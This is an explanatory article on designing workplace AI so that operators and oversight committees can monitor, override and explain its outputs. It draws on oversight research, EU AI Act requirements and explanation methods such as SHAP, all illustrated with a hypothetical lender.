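# Human-centred design of workplace AI: helping operators use, understand and explain its outputs to oversight committees

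## Who oversees workplace AI, and what they must be able to do

Human-centred design means basing a system's design on a study of its users, their tasks and their setting, and testing it with them repeatedly. For workplace AI, that study starts with the system's output, which may be a score, a recommendation, a text or a completed piece of work. Staff have to decide what to do with the output, and may later have to account for what they did.

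An operator is the person who receives an output in the course of work and acts on it, changes it or rejects it, such as a loan officer with a credit recommendation on the screen or a radiologist looking at a scan on which software has marked a suspect region. An oversight committee, such as a bank's model-risk committee or a hospital's AI governance board, approves, reviews, restricts or stops the use of the system but does not handle individual cases.

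Committee members learn about a system partly from its supplier's test results and their own organisation's statistics. For much of the rest, they depend on what operators notice, record and can still explain when asked. If an operator corrects an error without reporting it, the customer is helped but the committee doesn't learn about the error. A screen that helps operators decide well can therefore still fail the committee if it has no place to record the reasons for their decisions.

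### A lender with 1,000 applications a month

A hypothetical lender illustrates this dependence. Its AI system recommends approval or refusal for each of 1,000 loan applications from individuals every month. It is wrong on 100 of them, meaning that a careful reviewer with all the facts would decide the other way. Eight case officers make the final decisions. Each handles 125 applications a month, about six per working day, and twelve or thirteen of those come with a wrong recommendation. The oversight committee meets quarterly, so the system issues 3,000 recommendations between meetings, 300 of them wrong.

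Nobody at the lender knows which 300 these are. Defaults expose some of the bad approvals, often many months later, but the lender rarely learns that a refused applicant would have repaid. Committee members cannot reread 3,000 files, so they work from totals, samples and decision records. A decision record stores the inputs and output for one case, what the operator did and why, and any explanation, which is information provided with an output to account for how the system arrived at it.

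### The task layer and the oversight layer

Lawyers, engineers and psychologists use the phrase "human oversight" in different senses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared definition. Its twenty authors come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. By that measure, eight case officers who approve whatever the system recommends provide no effective oversight, even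 if oversight is part of their job.

The paper also ranks three jobs an organisation can give its overseers, from least to most demanding. The first is handover, where a person takes charge once the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, where the person must recognise a bad output while the system carries on as normal. The third, which the paper calls synergy, is to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately. At the lender, synergy would mean reversing the 100 wrong recommendations without changing the 900 right ones.

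The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the work, the AI system, the people who use it to do the work, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer includes the job of overseeing the task layer, the people who do that job, their tools and their own organisational setting. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the split with software that flags possible bleeding in head scans. In the task layer, radiologists and emergency clinicians review the regions that the software highlights. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits their decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how the system performs.

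The paper then divides oversight into three kinds. In real-time oversight, someone halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight works across many cases, often using data from days or weeks, and leads to retraining or redesigning the system or changing the task around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. The paper defines compliance overseers as monitoring "in real-time", which does not fit well with its own example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. A committee that meets four times a year is much closer to the example than to the definition.

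One person can hold roles in several of these layers. A case officer at the lender works in the task layer when deciding on a loan and in real-time oversight when checking the recommendation behind it. Committees do not belong to one fixed layer either. In the radiology example, a governance committee limits the AI system to certain patient groups, which is systemic oversight under the scheme's definitions because the decision affects many future cases. The lender's committee also takes on compliance oversight when it checks the system against lending law or the supplier's contract.

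Overseers at different layers have to share information, as a hiring example in the same paper shows. An AI system scores recorded job interviews from transcripts. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more often when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. The hiring manager sees a warning about one applicant's recording, while a technician sees ratings shift for a whole subgroup. A compliance officer has to judge whether the pattern amounts to unfair treatment, and can hardly do so without reports from both. When the researchers listed each person's responsibilities, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two formally designated overseers. This could happen in more places at a lender with eight officers, a technical team and a committee.

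### What monitoring and intervention require

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Overseers look for signs that something is wrong and step in once enough evidence has built up to justify it. Three conditions must hold for this to work.

Operators must have the relevant information in time and in one place. A case officer's information is fragmented if the system shows its estimate of an applicant's income but the payslips are in another program. The committee needs different information, such as override rates and loan outcomes by type of applicant, because a single accuracy figure can hide a problem with one group.

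Overseers must also notice the cue. An officer may miss the payslip even when it is in the file, because the layout makes it hard to find, because six files a day leave little time, or because the officer lacks the training or motivation to look.

They must then interpret it correctly. Suppose the payslip gives a higher income than the system used. The system may have misread the document, or it may be designed to leave out irregular overtime. Committees face the same difficulty with totals. If overrides double in one quarter, the system may have got worse, the officers may have become more careful, or a new manager may have told them to override more.

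Intervention adds two conditions. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation, coordination with colleagues and willingness to take responsibility. The action must also be feasible, meaning that it is available at that moment, suited to the risk, and reasonable in the time, effort and money it takes. One condition can be met without the other. A case officer may have full authority to override the system but have to write a page of justification each time, with a daily target that leaves no time for it. The committee may have the power to suspend the system but hesitate to use it if eight officers could not get through 1,000 applications without the system.

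The paper also warns that, in any design, explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. People are bad at passive monitoring over long periods, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting the AI's outputs quickly. If these problems are not solved, oversight can become merely symbolic, and overseers may be blamed for failures they never had the means to prevent.

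The five conditions rest on decades of research into automation, but Gaube and colleagues report no experiment testing them. Teams of co-authors filled in the framework's documentation template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This exercise can reveal a muddled division of roles, but it cannot show that an organisation meeting all five conditions catches more errors than one meeting three.

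### Relying too much and too little

An override is an operator's decision to replace or set aside an AI output. Operators can err by overriding too rarely or too often.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output. For example, the lender's system counts a one-off bonus as monthly salary and recommends a loan that the applicant cannot repay, and the officer approves it. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output. For example, the system correctly recommends approving a young applicant, but the officer refuses because the applicant's credit history is short.

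Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking. For example, a loan officer who would normally compare the stated income with the payslip skips this step because a recommendation is already on the screen. This does no harm when the system is right, but it leads to overreliance when the system is wrong. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias. An officer may check thoroughly and still approve a bad loan because nothing in the file revealed the error. The difference matters to designers because a prompt to check harder doesn't help an officer who lacks the necessary information.

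One month at the lender might look like this, again with invented figures.

| | Officers accept | Officers override |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation right (900) | 855 | 45 (underreliance) |
| AI recommendation wrong (100) | 40 (overreliance) | 60 |

The officers reduce the lender's wrong decisions from 100 to 85. They correct 60 of the system's errors, let 40 through and introduce 45 of their own. The committee sees a total of 105 overrides, and cannot tell from that total how many were corrections and how many were mistakes. If the officers had accepted every output, the committee would have seen no overrides, just as it might with a system that was always right.

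### What Article 14 of the AI Act demands

The EU's 2024 AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. It divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it. The lender is a deployer, and would also be a provider if it had built the system for its own use.

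The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Under the opening paragraph, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. Providers may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 then lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

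- Point (a): understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A case officer would need to know, for instance, that the system does badly with seasonal income.
- Point (b): remain aware of automation bias, which the text mentions by name, above all where a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. The lender's system is exactly of that kind.
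- Point (c): interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available tools and methods. An officer should know whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment or a place in a ranking.
- Point (d): decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. To reverse a refusal, the lender needs a way to reopen a case after the letter has gone out.
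- Point (e): intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. For a lender a safe state might be a queue of applications waiting for manual decisions.

Points (a) to (c) correspond roughly to the conditions for monitoring, and (d) and (e) to those for intervention. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be enabled to do these things, but it doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, which is much less than resistance to it. The lender's officers could therefore have every listed ability and still let 40 bad recommendations through.

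A case in the non-binding guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), shows why the law provides for individual overseers. A faulty sensor feeds wrong blood readings to a smart insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor reviews it, and the patient injects it.

Overseers need to be told a system's limits to understand them. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the provider's instructions for use must contain: the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and what could affect it, foreseeable risks, and the human oversight measures. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people, information that helps explain and interpret outputs, and how to collect and read the system's logs. These instructions are the natural baseline for a committee. If the provider stated 90% accuracy but officers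 override a third of recommendations, the committee can ask about the difference.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use when they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months covers two meetings of a quarterly committee, but many loans default later than that. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the records that financial-services law already requires.

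Organisations have a separate, weaker duty for staff in general. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The 2026 wording, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces in *AI literacy*, requires them to take measures to support the development of this literacy, but not to guarantee any individual's level. People who oversee a high-risk system must still meet the stricter test of necessary competence in Article 26, so a general AI course for all employees would do little to prove that eight case officers can judge credit recommendations.

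### Whether the law requires a committee

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an oversight committee. Both assign oversight to "natural persons". Article 14 comes closest to prescribing a group in its rule for remote biometric identification, which requires two competent people to confirm a match separately, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control. Otherwise, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Article 4 does not require organisations to appoint an AI officer.

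Oversight committees come from sector rules and institutions' own governance. Under Article 26, a bank or similar firm that follows the governance rules in financial-services law also fulfils the Act's basic duty to monitor. Those rules and a particular bank's internal policy therefore determine whether it needs a model-risk committee. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that national authorities also keep supervision of AI systems used by financial institutions, even in cases that would otherwise go to the EU's AI Office. In hospitals, a body like the radiology governance committee that Gaube and colleagues describe is part of clinical governance.

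The Act does push some deployers towards some form of governing body. According to a 2024 summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, organisations that use high-risk AI for credit scoring must assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover oversight measures and the internal governance that takes effect if a risk materialises. A lender could meet this requirement with a committee or one named executive. Either would exercise what AESIA calls human "command", the ability to monitor a system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it, if at all. AESIA distinguishes this from human involvement in each decision.

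### When the duties apply, and the draft standards

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the start dates, citing late technical standards as one reason. The amendment (2026/1744) took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list, including the lender's, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

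According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A lender that installed its system in 2026 and left its design unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely. Existing systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

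Standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 14 lacks. The European draft on oversight is prEN 18229-3, part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN describes the draft's main audience as organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The contents list groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A quarterly committee's work looks closest to retrospective review. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, situations where no human could intervene in time, help with interpreting outputs, and testing for automation bias. The draft also covers separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state.

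The draft may become final quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry ends positively, they skip the formal vote and hold the comments for the next version. It is unclear whether this procedure covers the draft, because it was adopted in 2025, and in December of that year AESIA still referred to a planned part 1 that combined oversight with logging and transparency.

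The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have their own draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105. A twelve-week ballot on it opened on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The draft gives guidance for organisations of every type, over the whole life of an AI system, so it covers both a lender that buys a system and the company that sells it.

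## Finding out what operators and committees need

A designer who wants the lender's case officers to correct more of the 100 wrong recommendations a month must first learn how those officers work, what they check and what they may have to justify later. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), usually called ISO 9241-210, sets out a general procedure for this with four activities: understand the context of use, specify the user requirements, produce designs, and evaluate them. ISO reviewed the edition in 2025 and confirmed it as current.

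The standard covers all interactive systems, from websites to vending machines. Its definition of a user includes people who use a system's output as well as those who operate it. On that reading, a committee member who studies a quarterly report on the credit system is a user, even if they never open the software.

### What each activity yields for an AI system

The context of use consists of the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment, including the organisation around them. For an AI system, a description of this context should cover who receives the output, at what point in the work, what else they consult, and what happens if the output is wrong. At the lender, it would include the fact that payslips are in a separate program and that officers have a daily target. The French telecoms company Orange gives the example of a customer service agent whose AI system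 recommends an offer for a customer. The agent may need only the two or three main factors behind the recommendation, whereas a data scientist would want a technical explanation.

The designer then turns needs into requirements that someone can test. For example, the need "Officers need to understand the income figure" might become the requirement "An officer can find the figure the system used, and the payslip behind it, within 30 seconds." Requirements from different people often conflict, and ISO makes resolving these trade-offs part of the activity.

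Designs start as sketches or simple mock-ups and become more realistic. A mock-up of an AI system should contain some wrong outputs, preferably real ones from the past. Otherwise users only see how the design works when the outputs are correct.

Evaluation produces user-test reports, field reports and long-term monitoring results. Orange considers laboratory tests essential but not enough, because people's trust in a system can change over months of real use.

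Designers repeat these activities as often as necessary. According to ISO, many needs emerge only during development, when users can respond to a proposed solution. A case officer may not think to ask how the system treats overtime until a mock-up shows an income figure that leaves it out.

### Ways to study the work

Sitting with people to observe their work can reveal habits they would not think to mention, such as an officer copying every income figure into a private spreadsheet because the system's history is hard to read. For the University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) combined observation with interviews of scientists and the developers who built AI tools for them. Simkute concluded that experts need proper training, support when they start using a tool and continuing contact with its developers, and that these should come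 before any work on explanations.

Observers may wait weeks to see a difficult case, so interviewers ask about past ones. They ask an officer to recall a real application that was hard to decide, then go through it in order: what the officer noticed first, what raised a doubt, what the officer checked, and what information was missing. Specific cases bring out details that officers would leave out if asked a general question such as "What do you need from the system?" However, people forget things and make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

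Task analysis breaks a job into steps and lists the goal, the decision and the information needed at each. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project, applies it to a pulp mill's digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips. Changes to the process take several hours to show an effect, so an operator cannot quickly see whether following a forecast was a mistake. The project also used work domain analysis, which starts from what the plant has to achieve and its safety limits, and works back to the tasks. This can uncover needs that current routines don't cover. At the lender, an analysis that started from the goal of lending to everyone who can repay would show that nobody checks whether refused applicants could have repaid.

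Researchers can also collect the questions that people want answered about an output. This method leads most directly to a choice of explanations.

### From questions to requirements

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a bank of such questions. They worked out which questions existing explanation techniques could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM and added questions that came up. Three of the bank's nine categories concern the system's training data, output and performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it made this prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if an input changed, what would change the prediction, and what would leave it the same.

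In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) describe a four-step method for designing AI explanations around users' questions. Designers collect questions from users, group and rank them, match the top groups to explanation techniques with engineers' help, and then design and test in rounds. The team tried it on a system that predicts patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation.

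The researchers interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. Five came from the hospital and four from the technology company. The interviewers first asked how participants currently assessed risk, then what they would want to know about an AI prediction, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions, between three and twelve per person, and 37 passages about the reasons behind them.

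| Question | Participants who asked it (of 9) | What the team decided to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why this risk? | 9 | The patient's features that contributed most to the score |
| What would lower it? | 6 | The changes in features that would lower the score most |
| What data did the system learn from? | 5 | The data's source, size, demographics and gaps |
| How well does it perform? | 4 | A confidence level with each prediction |

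A feature attribution answers "Why?" by giving each input's share in a score. "What would lower it?" calls for a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

The team based five requirements on the reasons participants gave. The design should help users discover less obvious information about a patient, find the most actionable next step, decide whether a patient deserves more of their time, judge how reliable a particular prediction is, and feel more confident about using the system.

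The first design failed the requirement about next steps. Its list of changes that would lower the risk score included past emergency visits, which can't be changed, and it didn't explain how doctors could make the changes that were possible. The team caught the problem before any further user test by comparing the design with the requirement and remembering what one participant had said about plausible and actionable advice. Engineers then barred the algorithm from suggesting changes to unchangeable features. With advice from healthcare experts, the team also linked common risk factors to resources, such as a vaccine order for pneumonia risk and support programmes for smoking.

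The case also shows how the method can miss what users need. The team ranked categories by the number of questions, and one participant with long experience of AI supplied 12 of the 54. People who know less about AI ask fewer questions, but they may need more help. No participant mentioned standard metrics when asking about performance; they wanted to know, for example, which patients the system might work less well for. The engineers doubted that general statements about such limits would be reliable or useful, so the team showed a confidence level for each prediction instead. This doesn't show which patients the system works less well for, and it could mislead users if the system makes wrong predictions about those patients with high confidence.

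The requirement to increase confidence is risky for oversight, because people who are more confident in a wrong prediction are more likely to over-rely on it. The list also omits accountability: none of the five requirements covers recording a decision or justifying it to anyone else, even though the participant with the 12 questions said that "at the end of the day we are responsible for what this does". The question bank would not have filled this gap, because its nine categories are all about the AI system.

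### What people in different roles wanted

Much of the literature assumes that each role needs its own kind of explanation. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) separate operators, such as doctors and bankers, from "validators", such as auditors and compliance officers. They say operators need quick, actionable explanations of single cases, while validators need structured information that fits regulatory standards and covers the system's general behaviour. An oversight committee would belong with the validators. The scheme is useful for deciding whom to interview, but it cannot replace the interviews because it is based on earlier literature and an imagined example.

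Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants included former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and consultants. All had postgraduate degrees, and the four who called themselves end users now mainly did other work. The results may therefore have little relevance to a loan officer with no technical training.

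Only about half of them always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Four said they did not care or need to know how a system worked. But when the interviewers asked whether more knowledge would have helped in past experiences, seven immediately agreed, including one of those four. How much explanation people seem to need therefore depends a good deal on how the interviewer asks.

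Participants more often wanted to know about the data than about the system's inner workings. They also wanted to see the system handle unusual cases, try out different inputs themselves and talk to the developers. Some had to explain the system to others. One described having to give a commander an answer without really knowing how the system had reached it. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation, and most participants had more than one role.

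The EXPLAIN project, which ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with 15 partners and eight use cases, found that users' needs depended on their task as well as their role. Operators working with forecasts needed to know how uncertain a prediction was. In a mining case, operators found an overview of sensor readings more useful than a list of available models. At a power plant, operators looking for faults rated feature attribution most helpful because it could direct a colleague to the right part of the plant. They wanted the AI system to raise alerts but take no action, and they preferred to open its dashboard only when they needed it.

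Circuit board inspectors needed to know which quality criterion a product had failed and where the fault appeared in the camera image. They also needed to know who had labelled the training data, who had developed the model and when it was last updated. A committee could well ask the same questions, so the lender might be able to collect some of this information once for both groups.

The EXPLAIN Project also found that operators think about causes, whereas feature attributions often reflect correlations. An operator who asks "Why?" may therefore get a correlation when they wanted a cause. This mismatch would be easy to miss in a list of questions.

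### Documenting who oversees what

Interviews show what individuals need, but someone still has to check that their jobs fit together. The 2026 oversight framework, which separates the work from its oversight, comes with a documentation template for checking this. Gaube and colleagues intend it for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators, and suggest using it in workshops and design reviews.

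The form first covers the work, including its risks, the AI system's known failures and the authority of the people involved. It then has fields for each kind of oversight in use, including its purpose and reporting lines. The last fields cover how, and how often, the overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Users can skip fields that don't apply.

The co-authors' four trial forms brought different problems to light.

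In the hiring case, the risk of diffused responsibility is probably between the technician and the compliance officer, though Gaube and colleagues do not name the two overseers. Either can stop the scoring system, but the form leaves that decision to their discretion and sets no threshold at which one of them must act, so each could reasonably wait for the other.

In air traffic control, the co-authors noted that controllers had heavy workloads and that the division of responsibilities between controllers and supervisors was unclear. They also saw that automation can disrupt teamwork if it ignores shared tools such as flight strips, the slips controllers use to track aircraft. A designer who studied each controller separately could miss this.

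In the insulin delivery case, the patient is both the operator and the main real-time overseer, sometimes with help from a parent or school nurse. The system often adjusts insulin while the patient is asleep, so oversight at night depends on alarms, and the form lists alarm fatigue as a risk. Clinicians review the data every quarter, but the logs may leave out exercise or illness. The compliance part of the form is blank for this case.

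The form for head scans includes an AI oversight committee. A cluster of overrides is one warning sign for those who monitor the system over time. But radiologists can ignore an AI output at their discretion, and the form requires them to document only clinically significant discrepancies, and only where local rules demand it. Unless the software logs the rest automatically, the committee will never see many of the overrides.

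Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers require technical experts, governance specialists and people who do the work. One person could complete every field alone and still describe the work incorrectly. At the lender, the most useful addition would be a named person and a threshold for each intervention. For example, the team leader would have to report any type of income error that officers find three times in a month.

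### Requirements for the lender

The table below shows what a short needs study at the lender might produce. The times are invented, but they fit the earlier figures of 1,000 applications and 105 overrides a month.

| | Case officer | Team leader | Committee member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accept or override this recommendation | Coach an officer or report a pattern | Continue, restrict or suspend the system |
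| Question | Which income did the system use, and do the documents support it? | Are officers overriding the right cases? | For which applicants does the system fail, and do officers notice? |
| Available time | 10 minutes per application | 2 hours a week | 1 hour of reading and 20 minutes of discussion a quarter |
| Needed information | Inputs beside the source documents, main reasons, known weaknesses | Overrides with reasons, and a sample of accepted cases | Errors and overrides by applicant group, sample decision records, changes to the system |

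Reviewing the week's 24 or so overrides for about five minutes each would take all of the team leader's two hours, leaving none for accepted cases. But the 40 wrong recommendations that officers let through each month are all among the 895 they accept. A random sample of 20 accepted cases a month would contain about one wrong recommendation, so the team leader needs a better way to choose cases, or more time.

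The needs of the committee member and the case officer also conflict. The committee would like a written reason for every decision. If each reason takes two minutes, an officer with 125 applications a month would spend more than four hours writing them. Asking for reasons only when officers override would take each officer less than half an hour a month, but the committee would not learn why officers accepted bad recommendations. The lender could ask for reasons for overrides and for a small random share of acceptances. It should settle this with both groups before anyone designs the screen.

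### How a needs study goes wrong

Developers sometimes guess what users need. Liao and colleagues allow a product team with limited access to users to go through the question bank and mark what seems relevant. This is quick and may be reasonable for a first sketch. But the bank came from techniques and designers, so a team that relies on it alone can finish the exercise without hearing from any operators. ISO names an inappropriate or incomplete understanding of user needs as a major source of system failure.

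Managers may also speak for operators. They are easier to book for an interview and often believe they know the work. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, participants talked about other people's need to understand AI more often than their own, and four denied that some other group needed its own kind of explanation. Several questions in the EXPLAIN project's interview protocol refer to "the operator" in the third person, such as one about the operator's attitude to giving feedback, and a manager could answer all of them fluently. The lender's team leader might say that officers need more training, when an officer would have said that the payslip takes four minutes to open.

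Committee members are easily overlooked because they do not use the interface. Liao and colleagues interviewed doctors and nurses, and the EXPLAIN project studied operators and data scientists. The participants in neither study could say what a committee needs to restrict or stop a system. If the lender first consults its committee after installation, it may find that the software never stored the explanation an officer saw, which no later report can recover.

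Finally, a team may mistake users' stated preferences for evidence of performance. The EXPLAIN guidebook reproduces a nine-item scale on which users rate whether an explanation was, for instance, informative, useful and satisfying. These ratings can identify a confusing screen but not whether the user would have noticed a wrong output. Users might even give high ratings to a fluent explanation of a bad recommendation. The guidebook advises combining surveys with observation and realistic tasks.

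### Whether the process produces better oversight

None of these studies compares a system designed this way with one designed differently. Liao and colleagues describe one hospital project, and their evidence that the process helped is the repaired list of risk factors, which the team judged against its own requirements. ISO states that ten years of use have validated its principles, but such experience does not isolate the effect of the process.

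A lender could run a small comparison in which one group of officers uses the supplier's standard screen and another uses a screen based on the needs study, with the same AI system and the same applications. For some applications, the AI's output would be a planted error, a wrong output that the organisers include to see whether officers catch it. The lender would then compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct recommendations it overturned, and how long it took. It could also give the committee both groups' decision records and test whether members could work out why an officer had accepted or overridden a recommendation.

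## Choosing what explanation to show with an output

Once the lender knows which questions its case officers and committee want to ask, it has to choose explanations that answer them. The six main kinds are feature attributions, counterfactual explanations, similar past cases, a stated confidence, cited evidence, and text written by a language model. Each answers a different question, and several can describe the system accurately without revealing an error in the case.

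One refused application shows most of these differences. The applicant is a sole trader, and for such applicants the lender's system calculates a risk score from three inputs. They are the debt ratio (debts divided by annual income), the number of recent late payments, and the years the business has been trading:

Risk = 0.20 + 0.30 × debt ratio + 0.04 × late payments − 0.01 × years trading

This applicant has a debt ratio of 0.8, three late payments and three years of trading, which gives a score of 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.53. The system recommends refusal because the score is 0.46 or above.

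### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

Anyone who can multiply can read the lender's formula and see what the system does with each input, for this applicant and for every other. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, contrasts such inherently readable models with "post-hoc" methods, which people apply to a system after its training, for example by changing the inputs and watching how the output responds. Some post-hoc methods explain a single output and others explain the system's general behaviour, while a short formula explains both.

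Many systems are far harder to read. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and it had 941 weights. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, warns that the limited explainability of complex models is a significant problem for both banks and regulators. Even a linear model can be so large that nobody can realistically check a decision by reading through its weights (Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*).

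If the lender can choose, a readable model lets its committee follow how the system reaches an output without relying on a second method that approximates it. The usual argument for a complex model is that it is more accurate, and the committee can ask for both models' error rates on the same past applications before accepting that argument.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution answers "Why this score?" by dividing the gap between this applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when they join a group of colleagues, taken over all the groups they could join. In an AI system,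 the inputs correspond to the employees and the score to the profit.

For an input i, the share φᵢ is a sum over every group S of inputs that leaves i out:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and v(S) is the score when the system has only those inputs. The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from the given number down to one, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before input i. The second is the change in the score when i joins the group. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when i is revealed, across every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

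Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this idea for SHAP, now a widely used family of attribution methods. They proved that, among methods that add up one share per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the system changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

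For a linear formula like the lender's, the order makes no difference and the calculation becomes very short, provided that absent inputs are replaced with their averages. An input's share is its weight times its distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The lender's average applicant has a debt ratio of 0.5, one late payment and eight years of trading, and scores 0.31.

| Input | This applicant | Average | Weight | Share |
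|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | +0.09 |
| Late payments | 3 | 1 | 0.04 | +0.08 |
| Years trading | 3 | 8 | −0.01 | +0.05 |

The shares add up to 0.22, the difference between the average score of 0.31 and this score of 0.53. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the formula's constant, here 0.20, as the starting point for the linear case, but adding the shares gives 0.53 only if you start from the average score.

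The order of the inputs matters when they interact. Suppose the system added a further 0.06 for applicants with both a debt ratio above 0.7 and more than two late payments. Whichever of those two inputs came later would trigger the extra 0.06. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 0.03 of it on average.

The formula doesn't specify what the system should use in place of a missing input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Lundberg and Lee's proof of a single correct answer holds only once someone has chosen this. The choice can reverse the direction of a share. If the lender compared this applicant with one whose inputs were all zero, the shares would be +0.24, +0.12 and −0.03. Three years of trading would then appear to count in the applicant's favour, whereas they count against the applicant when the comparison is with the average. Both attributions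 are exact, so the screen has to show which comparison was used.

Correlated inputs raise a related problem. One approach replaces missing inputs with values taken at random from other applicants, so the credit it gives each input reflects what the model actually uses. Another picks only values that are plausible given the known inputs, which spreads credit to related inputs. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index. The second approach still gave body mass index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the model. That result would mislead an engineer looking for a fault, but it could help a committee check whether a system relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates.

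The other difficulty is computation, because thirty inputs form more than a billion groups. General-purpose software therefore tries a random sample of them and gives slightly different shares on each run. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms and list fast methods without this random variation for linear models and for models built from decision trees. LIME, an older method, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the system on them, and fits a simple linear formula in which the copies closest to the original case count most. The formula's weights become the attribution.

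### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. At the lender, the sole trader would score 0.45 with one late payment instead of three, and the loan would pass.

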